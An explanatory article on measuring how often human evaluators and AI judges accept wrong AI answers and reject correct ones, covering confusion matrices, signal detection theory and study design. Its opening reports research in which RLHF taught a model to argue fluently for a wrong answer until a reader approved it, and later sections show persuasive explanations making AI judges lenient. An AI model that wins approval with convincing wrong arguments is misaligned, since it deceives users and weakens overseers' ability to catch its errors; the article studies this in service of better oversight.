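# Measuring how often human evaluators accept wrong AI answers and reject right ones

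## The four possible outcomes when a person judges an AI answer

People who check an AI system's answers can make two kinds of mistake. They can approve a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Researchers measure both by having people judge answers whose correctness is already known, then counting each kind of mistake. These mistakes also matter outside the laboratory because developers use human verdicts to compare and train models.

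Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) collected several hundred such verdicts in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one trial, a reader had three minutes to judge a language model's answer to a question about a long story. The question was whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in the story, were really robots or an alien race. The correct answer was robots, but the model answered that they were an alien race. It argued fluently, using quotations from the text as evidence that the Belphins came from another solar system, had a different physiology and breathed different air. The reader found this evidence sufficient and approved the answer.

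An earlier version of the same model had also picked the alien race, but with a clumsier argument. The evaluator (the person who decides whether an AI answer is correct) rejected it after noticing that the quoted passage did not rule out robots. The same wrong answer was therefore accepted in one trial and rejected in the other because the arguments for it differed.

### Gold labels

Calling the first reader's verdict a mistake requires a better way of finding the right answer than three minutes of skimming. The gold label is the record of whether an answer is really correct. It comes from a method that is more reliable than the evaluator's own judgement but may still be wrong.

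*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) got the gold labels for the Belphin question and several thousand others from annotators who read the whole passage with no time limit. The researchers estimated that reading a passage and answering all 20 questions on it took each annotator 50 to 60 minutes. Three or five annotators answered each question, and the gold label was the majority answer among them and the question writer. The researchers discarded a question if no option won more than half of the votes, or if most annotators thought it ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions.

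Pang and colleagues checked the gold labels by giving 367 of the questions to new readers, three per question. The new readers' majority vote matched the gold label 93.5% of the time overall, and 89.1% of the time on the harder half of the dataset (questions that most people get wrong when they have only 45 seconds). The question writer's answer also differed from the final label in about 4% of cases. A mismatch doesn't show which answer was wrong, and some will be mistakes by the new readers. Still, the labels are least reliable on hard questions, which are the natural choice for testing whether evaluators can be fooled.

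Some tasks, such as programming, allow a more mechanical check. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. In a pilot, their evaluators wrote between two and three simple tests per program. The gold label depends on the quality of the tests, but it is based on far more tests than the evaluator's verdict is.

A gold label can also be accurate but record something different from what the evaluator was asked to judge. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of automated judges (AI models in the evaluator's role), the label recorded whether an answer repeated one particular false claim that the researchers had planted, while the judges were asked to flag any factual error. Human reviewers checked 25 cases that looked like judge mistakes because the judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted claim. In 22 of them, the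 answer contained a different factual error. In two others the label was wrong, and one case was unclear. None of the 25 was a confirmed mistake by the judge, though with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

### The table and the rates

Once every answer has both a gold label and a verdict, it falls into one of four cells. The usual name for the resulting table is a confusion matrix. Suppose an evaluator judges 200 answers, of which 160 are correct by the gold label and 40 are wrong. The numbers are invented:

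| | Evaluator judges it correct | Evaluator judges it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| **Answer is wrong** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator judges correct, which here is 20 of 40, or 50%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the evaluator judges wrong, which here is 8 of 160, or 5%. Each rate uses only one row, so neither depends on how many answers are in the other.

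Evaluator accuracy is the share of all verdicts, across both rows, that match the gold label. Here it is (152 + 20) / 200, or 86%. Because it combines the two kinds of mistake, it can look good even when evaluators accept half of the wrong answers.

The approval rate is the share of all answers that the evaluator judges correct, rightly or wrongly. Here it is 172 of 200, or 86%. It equals the accuracy in this example only because the evaluator caught 20 wrong answers, which count toward accuracy, and missed another 20, which count toward approval. The approval rate is easy to measure because it needs no gold labels, but without them it cannot show whether the approvals were deserved.

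The share of approved answers that are wrong is often mistaken for the false acceptance rate. In the table, that share is 20 of 172, or about 12%, while the false acceptance rate is 50%. Users can use the share to judge how far to trust an approval, but researchers need the false acceptance rate to know what share of wrong answers the evaluator approves.

The share of wrong answers that people accept and the share of their approvals that are wrong can move in opposite directions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw an explanation arguing that it was correct. With the explanation, people accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, up from 54.2%. But the share of their approvals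 that were wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", fell from 47.3% to 43.9%, because they also accepted many more correct answers. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the rise of four points reflects only a few verdicts and is weak evidence about the effect of explanations. The figures still show that a change in false trust does not establish whether people accepted more or fewer of the wrong answers.

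Mistakes in the gold label most affect the error rate for whichever row is smaller. Suppose five of the 160 answers in the top row were actually wrong and the evaluator approved all five. Moving them to the bottom row raises the false acceptance rate from 50% to 56% (25 of 45) but barely changes the false rejection rate. When most answers are correct, mislabeling one answer in forty can therefore shift the false acceptance rate by several points.

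Researchers also need a rule for evaluators who cannot decide. Wen and colleagues offered evaluators five levels of confidence, from certainty that the model's answer was wrong to certainty that it was right, with "not sure" in the middle. They counted only the top two levels as approval. An evaluator who was unsure about a wrong answer was therefore counted as correctly rejecting it, and one who was unsure about a correct answer was counted as falsely rejecting it. Counting "not sure" as approval would have raised the false acceptance rate and lowered the false rejection rate, even with the same responses from evaluators.

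### Counts from real experiments

Real data can produce a table much like the invented one. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people sort images, either geometric shapes into two types or pictures into real and fake. Each image came with advice that the researchers had generated themselves but presented as an AI's output, so they knew which pieces were wrong. Participants followed 2,595 of the 5,742 wrong pieces of advice and went against 3,266 of the 22,554 correct ones, for a false acceptance rate of 45% and a false rejection rate of 14%. The approval rate was 77%, and accuracy, calculated from the same counts, was 79%.

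In that study, however, "accepting" advice means only that the participant's classification matched it. The 45% therefore includes both people whom the advice misled and people who would have made the same mistake without it, such as taking a fake face for a real one.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tried to isolate the first group. They pooled ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos, and looked at cases where a person's own judgement differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's advice 34% of the time when the AI was right, and kept their own correct judgement 80% of the time when it was wrong. In the table's terms, the false acceptance rate was 20% and the false rejection rate was 66%, nearly the reverse of the pattern in Peters and Scharlau's data.

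The tasks and the people differ, but at least part of the reversal comes from the denominators. Berger and colleagues' figures leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and those cases include most of the easy acceptances of both correct and wrong advice. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answers its denominator includes.

### What "false positive" refers to

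The term "false positive" is also ambiguous. In statistics, it means a result that indicates something is present when it is not. Researchers have differed on what that "something" is, depending on what the evaluator is looking for.

If the evaluator is looking for correct answers, approval is the positive event. Wen and colleagues use this convention, so their "human false positive rate" is the false acceptance rate. Berger and colleagues use it too, with terms from signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. They call following correct advice a "hit" and following incorrect advice a "false alarm". *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* uses the same convention where no AI is involved, so believing a false statement is a false alarm and disbelieving a true one is a "miss".

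An evaluator may instead be looking for errors, as a proofreader does. Rejection is then the positive event, so a false alarm is a false rejection and a miss is an undetected error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which deals with automated judges, uses the term this way when it recommends tracking the false-alarm rate on work already known to be good. The apparent "false positives" in *Eval-Pair Matrix* were also rejections. Comparing a false-alarm rate from Berger and colleagues with one from *Beyond Accuracy* would therefore mean comparing opposite mistakes, and a reader could not tell this from the numbers alone.

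The denominator usually shows which kind of error a rate describes. A rate computed over wrong answers concerns false acceptance (or its complement, the share of errors caught), and a rate computed over correct answers concerns false rejection. Plainer names would make this check unnecessary. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), another study of automated judges, uses "false pass" and "false fail". It reports that one judge had a false-pass rate of 39.9% and a false-fail rate of 1.8% when assessing whether an AI agent had done its task correctly. With these names, readers don't need to look up a convention to see that the judge was far too lenient.

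### How verdicts become a training signal

Developers also use human verdicts to train the models being judged, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first judge a model's answers, either one at a time or by picking the better of two. Asking people about every answer produced during training would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the human verdicts and score each new answer. They then adjust the answering model, over many rounds, so that its answers score higher. "Training for approval" is a broader term for any method, including RLHF, that adjusts a model to score better with human evaluators or with a reward model that imitates them. RLHF usually doesn't use the gold label, because developers ask people when no cheap and reliable check exists. As Wen and colleagues point out, the reward model therefore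 inherits the weaknesses of the people it imitates. If the 200 verdicts in the table above were used for training, all 172 approvals would count in the model's favour, including the 20 for wrong answers, and the 8 rejections of correct answers would count against it.

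## Why overall accuracy can hide accepted errors

Evaluator accuracy is an average of two success rates: the share of correct answers that the evaluator approves, and the share of wrong answers that the evaluator rejects. The mix of answers sets the weights. If s is the share of correct answers among those judged, then

accuracy = s × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − s) × (1 − false acceptance rate)

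For the invented table of 200 answers, where s was 0.8, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, the same 86% we got by counting the verdicts.

When s is 0.8, a one-point rise in the false rejection rate lowers accuracy four times as much as a one-point rise in the false acceptance rate, because there are four times as many correct answers as wrong ones. When s is 0.9, it lowers accuracy nine times as much. An evaluator can therefore accept a much larger share of wrong answers and keep the same accuracy by rejecting a slightly smaller share of correct ones.

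### Two evaluators with the same accuracy

Call the evaluator from that table A, and suppose that a stricter evaluator, B, judges the same 200 answers. B's numbers are also invented.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 160 | 8 | 24 |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 10% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 15% |
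| Accuracy on these 200 answers | 86% | 86% |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers were correct | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy if 95% of answers were correct | 92.75% | 85.25% |

Evaluators A and B each make 28 mistakes, so their overall accuracy is the same. But A accepts five times as many wrong answers as B. This matters to someone relying on their approvals, because about 12% of the answers A accepts are wrong, compared with about 3% for B (4 of 140).

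The tie also depends on the share of answers that are correct, and occurs only when that share is exactly 80%. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, B's overall accuracy is 15 points higher than A's. When 95% of the answers are correct, A's is 7.5 points higher, even though A accepts half of the wrong ones.

Evaluator A's accuracy can also rise over time without A getting any better at catching errors. As a model improves from 50% to 80% to 95% correct answers, A's accuracy rises from 72.5% to 86% to 92.75%.

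These projections assume that an evaluator's two error rates stay the same when the mix changes, but the rates may change too. *Represented but misread* (2026) shows why with an experiment in which language models had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a text. The researchers told the models either that 20% of the texts came from an AI or that 80% did. In 48 of 72 comparisons, the higher figure made the models more likely to answer "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure it received. Their ability to tell the two kinds of text apart was much steadier. In the 14 comparisons where neither setting produced near-uniform answers, readiness to say "AI" shifted reliably every time, while the ability to tell the texts apart shifted reliably in only three.

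That experiment changed the models' assumptions about the mix of right and wrong answers, and it involved no people. Still, it gives a reason to be careful about applying error rates from a test set where half the answers are wrong to work where errors are rare. Accuracy combines how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones with which verdict the judge leans towards, and the experiment separates the two.

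### Discrimination and the approval threshold

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* explains that observed accuracy depends both on how well a person can distinguish two states of the world and on how cautiously they respond. Signal detection theory measures these two factors separately.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the evaluator some amount of evidence that it is correct. Correct answers usually give more evidence than wrong ones, but the amount varies within each group, so some wrong answers look more convincing than some correct ones. The evaluator approves every answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the simplest version for visual perception, in which the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. Here, one curve would be for wrong answers and the other for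 correct answers.

Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the evaluator can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. The approval threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for an evaluator who approves readily and positive for one who demands more evidence.

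Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two error rates are enough to work out d′ and c. The conversion uses a function called z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the formulas that recent work on AI judgements still uses:

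d′ = z(1 − false rejection rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(1 − false rejection rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

For evaluator A, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.5) is 0, so d′ is 1.64 and c is −0.82. For evaluator B, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.32 and c is 0.12. Both have an overall accuracy of 86%, but B is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and A is much more inclined to approve answers.

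Data from people can differ just as much in d′ and c. The overall rates in Peters and Scharlau's image-sorting experiment (45% false acceptance and 14% false rejection) give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about −0.5. Berger and colleagues, who used the equal-width version of the model for their ten datasets, found rates that give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. On these figures, people who had already disagreed with the AI needed a lot of evidence before they adopted its answer, and they were poor at telling when they should. The values are rough because both calculations pool many people and the two studies counted different cases.

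Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for human oversight in general. They define sensitivity as how well people detect errors, and response bias as people's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. In the terms used here, an overseer who rarely reports errors has a low approval threshold. Langer and colleagues argue that features of the task, the AI system and the person can each affect either sensitivity or response bias. They also extend the framework to unfair outputs, for which researchers must first choose a standard of fairness, much as a study of correctness needs gold labels.

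*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding form of oversight as one in which people intervene on bad outputs and trust good ones, since unnecessary intervention has its own risks. An overseer who rejected everything would catch every error but fall short of this standard by also rejecting the good outputs.

### What happens when only the threshold moves

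Suppose an evaluator has a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold midway between the centres of the two curves. The threshold is then 0.75 standard deviations from each centre. The evaluator accepts 22.7% of wrong answers and rejects 22.7% of correct ones, so accuracy is 77.3% whatever the mix of correct and wrong answers.

Now the evaluator becomes readier to approve, and c falls to −0.5, with no change in d′. The cut-off is only 0.25 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for wrong answers, so false acceptance rises to 40.1%. It is 1.25 below the centre of the curve for correct answers, so false rejection falls to 10.6%. In a batch of 1,000 answers of which 700 are correct, the change looks like this:

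| | c = 0 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 300 | 68 | 120 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 700 | 159 | 74 |
| Total mistakes | 227 | 194 |
| Accuracy | 77.3% | 80.6% |

Accuracy rose by more than three points even though evaluators accepted 52 more wrong answers. On a batch with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 77.3% to 74.7%.

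The evaluator in this example has also moved close to the threshold that maximizes accuracy. To make the fewest mistakes, an evaluator should approve an answer whenever it is more likely to be correct than wrong, given the evidence and how common correct answers are. Under the equal-width model, this threshold is c = ln[(1 − s)/s] / d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a d′ of 1.5 and 70% correct answers, it is −0.56.

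When correct answers are even more common, the threshold that maximizes accuracy is very lenient. With 90% correct answers, it is about −1.46, and an evaluator using it accepts about 76% of the wrong ones. Accuracy is then 91.2%, compared with 90% for approving every answer unread. People can also adjust their threshold to the rewards on offer, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes, so a bonus for accuracy on a batch like this would be an incentive to accept most wrong answers.

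### Recommendations and people's thresholds

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for threshold shifts in people. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether each set contained a particular theme. The sets came from word puzzles with deliberate red herrings, so a theme could seem present when it wasn't.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five conditions. A control group worked without AI. Three groups saw an AI's yes-or-no recommendation. One saw it alone, one with an explanation and uncertainty cues, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The researchers prepared the AI output in advance with GPT-4 and arranged for it to be right 70% of the time. Everyone did ten training trials with feedback, then ten test trials without it.

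All three kinds of recommendation lowered the threshold relative to the control group. The shift in c was −0.19 for a recommendation on its own, −0.34 with an explanation and −0.21 with exploration tools. The shift of −0.09 for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation was not statistically significant. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly across the five conditions. A researcher who compared only accuracy and decision time would have missed the change in threshold and reported only the time saved. People took 28.9 seconds per decision with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds with the exploration tools alone.

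People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds further between training and test, while the control group and the group without recommendations did not. Between the two phases, d′ improved in every group, most in the one that explored the evidence unaided.

Benk and Miller describe performance as identical across conditions, which is a stronger claim than their result supports. A test that finds no significant difference in accuracy may have missed a real one, particularly when each person completes only ten trials per phase. To claim that performance is equal, researchers would need to show that the data rule out any difference large enough to matter, allowing for sampling error.

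Their threshold also measures readiness to say that a theme is present, which is slightly different from readiness to approve an AI's answer. The AI gave yes-or-no recommendations, so agreeing with it could mean saying no. A lower threshold is not necessarily worse, either. The control group was very reluctant to say yes, with a baseline c of 1.16 in the researchers' statistical model, so the recommendations moved people closer to the midpoint.

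The paper's conclusion about expertise needs the most caution. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but no different threshold, from which Benk and Miller infer that experts are as susceptible as novices. But the participants were lay people, and spotting themes in word sets is very different from reviewing code or medical advice. The experiment shows that an AI's recommendation can shift people's thresholds in a way that a test of accuracy does not detect, but it is much less informative about how large the shift would be in professional work.

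### Explanations and automated judges

Automated judges allow a more controlled comparison because researchers can give a judge the same answer with and without an explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, did this with 14 AI models that can process images. The questions were about medical images, charts, and pictures chosen because models often make things up about them. Of the 180 candidate answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were correct.

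The judges saw each answer alone or with a text supporting it, which was a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning or a deliberately persuasive argument. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all of these texts, for wrong answers as well as correct ones. The averages across the 14 judges were:

| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 57.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 70.1% |
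| False rejection rate | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

The share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. Accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to 56.4–56.7%, because the judges also approved many more correct answers. The average threshold dropped by 0.39 to 0.45. The average change in d′ was close to zero, though the data are consistent with a modest loss or gain (from −0.16 to +0.26 for plain justifications).

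The two changes offset each other for Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the smaller judges. Without explanations, it rejected 64 of the 96 wrong answers and approved 33 of the 84 correct ones, for a total of 97 right verdicts. With plain justifications, it rejected only 26 wrong answers but approved 64 correct ones, for a total of 90. Its accuracy fell only from 54% to 50%, but its false acceptance rate more than doubled, from 33% to 73%. This judge barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones in either condition, so almost the only change was that it approved more answers.

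Another judge, Gemma 3-27B, became 1.7 to 6.7 points more accurate even though it caught fewer errors. A lower threshold explains only part of this, because its d′ also increased, by 0.66 with step-by-step reasoning. The explanations seem to have helped it recognise correct answers while making it more lenient overall. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient.

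The gold labels were imperfect. When four people reviewed a sample of the questions, a majority agreed with the recorded answer in about 93% of cases. Wrong labels could make the judges look worse than they were, but can't account for the shift, because each answer kept the same label with and without an explanation.

The lower c is harder to interpret because the formulas give the same result whether the judge demands less evidence or keeps the same standard while every answer starts to look better supported. Perception researchers face this ambiguity too. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination is Related to Asymmetric Interhemispheric Alpha Traveling* points out that a shift in c can come from a change in how people perceive the stimulus.

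Cai and colleagues ran two control conditions. Generic filler text, which had the form of an explanation but no relevant content, made the judges slightly stricter (+0.08). An explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter (+0.95). So the judges became lenient only when the explanation's content supported the answer. The value of c doesn't show whether they then required less evidence or mistook the explanation for evidence.

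### When more detail raises false rejection

Explanations do not always push judges towards approval. *Beyond Accuracy* reports an experiment in which five automated judges checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each of the 19 tasks had one correct recommendation and one that broke exactly one requirement. The researchers varied how much the recommendation said about the checking behind it, from nothing to a detailed account claiming that each requirement had been verified. They collected 4,551 usable verdicts.

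The judges caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations however detailed the account was. But when the reviews had no label saying which restaurant they described, the false rejection rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The accuracy figures alone don't show that every additional mistake was a rejection of a correct recommendation, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the detailed accounts made the judges miss more errors.

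The threshold rose from 0.94 to about 1.58. The paper reports these values as negative because it treats rejection as the positive event. A lower c in this paper therefore means a stricter judge, the opposite of Cai and colleagues' usage.

The accompanying claim that discrimination held steady is weaker than it looks, because the judges were catching nearly every error. When an error rate is zero, z has no finite value, so researchers add a small correction to the counts. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of accepted errors and 1 to the number of wrong answers. An evaluator who accepts none of 10 wrong answers then gets a false acceptance rate of 4.5% and a z of −1.69, while one who accepts none of 100 gets 0.5% and a z of −2.58. The second evaluator's d′ is 0.89 higher, even though neither accepted any errors. When evaluators catch nearly every error, d′ partly reflects the number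 of trials, and the raw counts of accepted errors are more informative.

The judges' stated reasons help explain their strictness. In about 60% of false rejections, the judges said they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed that complaint and, for the most elaborate accounts, cut the false rejection rate by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected judges. Those three still rejected more correct answers as the accounts became more detailed. The rates for the other two judges, both versions of Claude Opus, changed little.

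Different judges can't fully explain the opposite results, because Gemma 3-27B took part in both experiments, and explanations made it more lenient about images and stricter about restaurants. The difference between the tasks may matter more. In the restaurant task, judges could always see the review that exposed the error and already caught almost every error, so persuasion had little room to increase false acceptance. In the image task, judges often couldn't answer the questions themselves and their verdicts were not much better than chance, so a plausible explanation had more scope to mislead them.

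Question difficulty does not fully explain why judges accept wrong answers either. Cai and colleagues also tested deliberately wrong answers to easy questions, ones the judges could answer correctly themselves 93% of the time. Persuasive arguments still reduced the share of these wrong answers that judges rejected from 84% to 77%. The set contained no correct answers, so the result cannot establish whether the judges became more willing to approve answers or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

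Neither experiment had human evaluators make the same judgements, and which way an explanation would shift people on these tasks remains to be tested. The contrast is still useful for measurement because an explanation can change either error rate, and the change in accuracy does not necessarily show which one changed.

### Balanced accuracy and d′ as replacements

The obvious objection is that these problems call only for a better single number. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two success rates, is the leading candidate. It removes s from the formula, so it does not change merely because the answers improve. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for automated judges, starting from a closely related measure called Youden's J:

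J = (1 − false rejection rate) − false acceptance rate

Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. Evaluators A and B have the same ordinary accuracy, but A's balanced accuracy is 72.5% (J = 0.45) and B's is 87.5% (J = 0.75).

J also matters when developers use approval rates to compare models, because the approval rate equals the false acceptance rate plus s × J. If one model's share of correct answers is ten points higher than another's, evaluator A's approval rates for the two models will differ by only 4.5 points, and evaluator B's by 7.5. A higher J preserves more of the real difference, but only if the evaluator has the same two error rates for both models. If one model's wrong answers are more convincing, its approval rate can be higher even if its answers are no better.

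Like accuracy, though, balanced accuracy can miss a rise in accepted errors. A third invented evaluator, with A's error rates swapped, accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of correct ones. This evaluator also scores 72.5%, but accepts a tenth as many wrong answers as A. Similarly, if an evaluator with a d′ of 1.5 moves from a slightly strict threshold (c = 0.25) to a slightly lenient one (c = −0.25), false acceptance nearly doubles, from 15.9% to 30.9%, while balanced accuracy stays at 76.6%.

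The same problem appears in real data. Calculated from the averages that Cai and colleagues report, the judges' balanced accuracy was about 59.5% without explanations and about 58.5% with them. False acceptance rose by more than 12 points with explanations, but balanced accuracy fell by only about one point because it gives equal weight to false acceptance and false rejection. Their test set was already split almost evenly between right and wrong answers, so balancing it could have made little difference.

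Using d′ alone fails more directly because d′ is designed to exclude the threshold. An evaluator with a d′ of 1.5 may accept 23%, 40%, or 76% of wrong answers, depending on c. Reporting both d′ and c solves this problem, since together they determine both error rates, but it relies on the assumption that the bell curves have equal width. If the widths differ, moving the threshold alone can change the calculated d′, so a shift in readiness to approve can look partly like a change in ability. The two error rates don't need this assumption because they are calculated by counting verdicts.

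The false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate can move independently, so no single figure can replace them. Any formula that combines them also determines how much weight each gets. In ordinary accuracy, the weights depend on the mix of correct and wrong answers rather than on a deliberate choice. Balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, which is reasonable only if accepting a given share of wrong answers does as much harm as rejecting the same share of correct ones.

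## Designing the study and reporting both rates

To measure both error rates, researchers need enough wrong answers and enough correct ones, with reliable gold labels for both. Medical researchers face the same problem, since a diagnostic test can miss a disease or indicate one that the patient doesn't have. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report on the accuracy of a medical test should include. (STARD stands for Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy.) In a study of evaluators, the evaluator takes the place of the medical test, and the gold label replaces the "reference standard", the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the disease.

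### Where the gold labels come from

A second opinion from someone working under the same conditions as the evaluator isn't reliable enough to serve as a gold label. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, different evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the gold label, which came from the full set of tests. This suggests that the evaluators often made the same mistakes. If one evaluator's verdicts had served as gold labels for another's, those shared mistakes would have counted as correct verdicts.

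Mechanical tests are easy to repeat, but they exist for few tasks and catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. Careful readers or experts with no time limit can judge many more kinds of answer, but they cost much more.

Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain the reasoning behind each checklist item, and two of their warnings apply to studies of evaluators. Knowing the test result may sway the people who establish the true diagnosis, which would make the test look more accurate than it is. Bias can also arise when some patients get one reference standard and others get another. The people who make the gold labels therefore should not see the evaluators' verdicts, and researchers should use one labelling method for all the answers.

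### The model's own errors or errors written for the study

When a study uses errors that the model made itself, evaluators face the mistakes they would meet in practice, at their natural level of difficulty. But researchers can't control how many errors they get, and they need a gold label for every answer. A strong model may also make most of its errors on the hardest questions, where labels are least reliable.

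Researchers who write the errors themselves know which answers are wrong and can choose how many to include, as Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did by planting errors in 30% of answers. But an evaluator who catches a crude planted error might miss a subtle natural one. Cohen and colleagues warn of a similar problem in medical studies, where comparing severely ill patients with healthy people can inflate estimates of accuracy. Planted errors should therefore match the correct answers in length, style and level of detail, and even then the false acceptance rate applies only to the kind of errors planted.

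Another option is to tell a model which answer to defend, so that it argues for the wrong one half of the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that this gives equal statistical power for right and wrong answers. They decided against it because they wanted to know whether people defer to an answer they know is the model's real one. A model may also argue less well for an answer it would not have chosen.

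Their own study shows that a model can correct its error during a live conversation, which leaves the person no error to catch. They gave 192 people two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each person answered alone, then talked to a language model and could revise the answer. The researchers had recorded the model's answers in advance, and they gave each person three questions the model had got right and one it had got wrong. The person ended up with the correct answer in 72 of the 192 conversations about a question the model had got wrong, but in 20 of those 72, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation.

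Measured against the recorded answers, 120 of 192 people (62.5%) either accepted the wrong answer or ended up undecided. Leaving out the 20 conversations raises the figure to 70%. Even that figure is uncertain, because the researchers checked only the 72 successful conversations for such changes. To measure false acceptance, it is safer to fix the text of each answer beforehand and show everyone the same text.

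### The share of wrong answers and what evaluators know about it

Most answers from a good model are correct, so a random sample contains few wrong ones. If 80% are correct, researchers must collect 625 judgements to get 125 of wrong answers. If half are correct, they need only 250. If each judgement took ten minutes, the limit Wen and colleagues set per program, the larger sample would take about 104 hours of evaluators' time and the smaller about 42. Their whole study took 150 hours.

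A balanced sample is therefore cheaper, but it does not represent the model's normal output. Wen and colleagues drew two samples. The first had 200 questions that the two models being compared had either both answered correctly or both answered wrongly, with a balance of correct and wrong answers. The second had 50 questions that only one of the models had answered correctly. To estimate overall approval and accuracy, they weighted each response to restore the natural proportions.

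Weighting can correct for the mix of answers, but not for any change in how people judge when errors are unusually common. Bossuyt and colleagues note that the error rates of medical tests also vary with the setting and with how patients present. To learn how evaluators would judge in ordinary use, researchers need at least one sample with a realistic share of errors, even if it is too small for precise estimates.

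Telling evaluators roughly how often the model is right gives them a common starting point, and it is realistic when users would know the model's record. Recchia and colleagues told people that the model was right most of the time but not always, which was true of the questions they saw. Giving evaluators no figure avoids pushing them in either direction, but they will still bring their own assumptions. Recchia and colleagues point out that even highly trained judges may assume a model is competent because someone is paying them to evaluate it. Either choice is defensible if the report states how often the model was actually right and quotes the instructions exactly. Giving evaluators a false figure would make the results hard to apply to other settings.

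### Time, tools and the choice of evaluators

A time limit preserves the gap between the evaluator and the source of the gold labels. It can also imitate real conditions. Wen and colleagues note that public feedback on AI answers often comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on it. But the resulting error rates describe people working under that limit, and could be quite different without it.

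Studies also differ in the tools they let evaluators use. Wen and colleagues let programmers write and run their own tests, but disabled copying so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people could research a model's long answers online. Doing so made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong, so researchers shouldn't assume that more tools will reduce false acceptance. It also helps to record effort, such as the time spent and the number of tests written, because a higher error rate on one model's answers could mean that evaluators didn't try as hard.

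Screening can change the result before the main study begins. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people, gave each ten practice answers, and dropped those with very low accuracy, particularly anyone who agreed blindly with the model. The 35 who remained probably accepted fewer wrong answers than an unscreened group would have. Recchia and colleagues instead preregistered rules that excluded people who averaged under two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. Such rules test attention without directly selecting for the outcome the study measures.

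### Yes-or-no judgements and comparisons

Much human feedback is a choice between two answers. Such choices work well for ranking models, and Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on them. But comparisons alone can't give a false acceptance rate, because someone who must choose between two wrong answers will always pick a wrong one, whether or not they would have approved it on its own.

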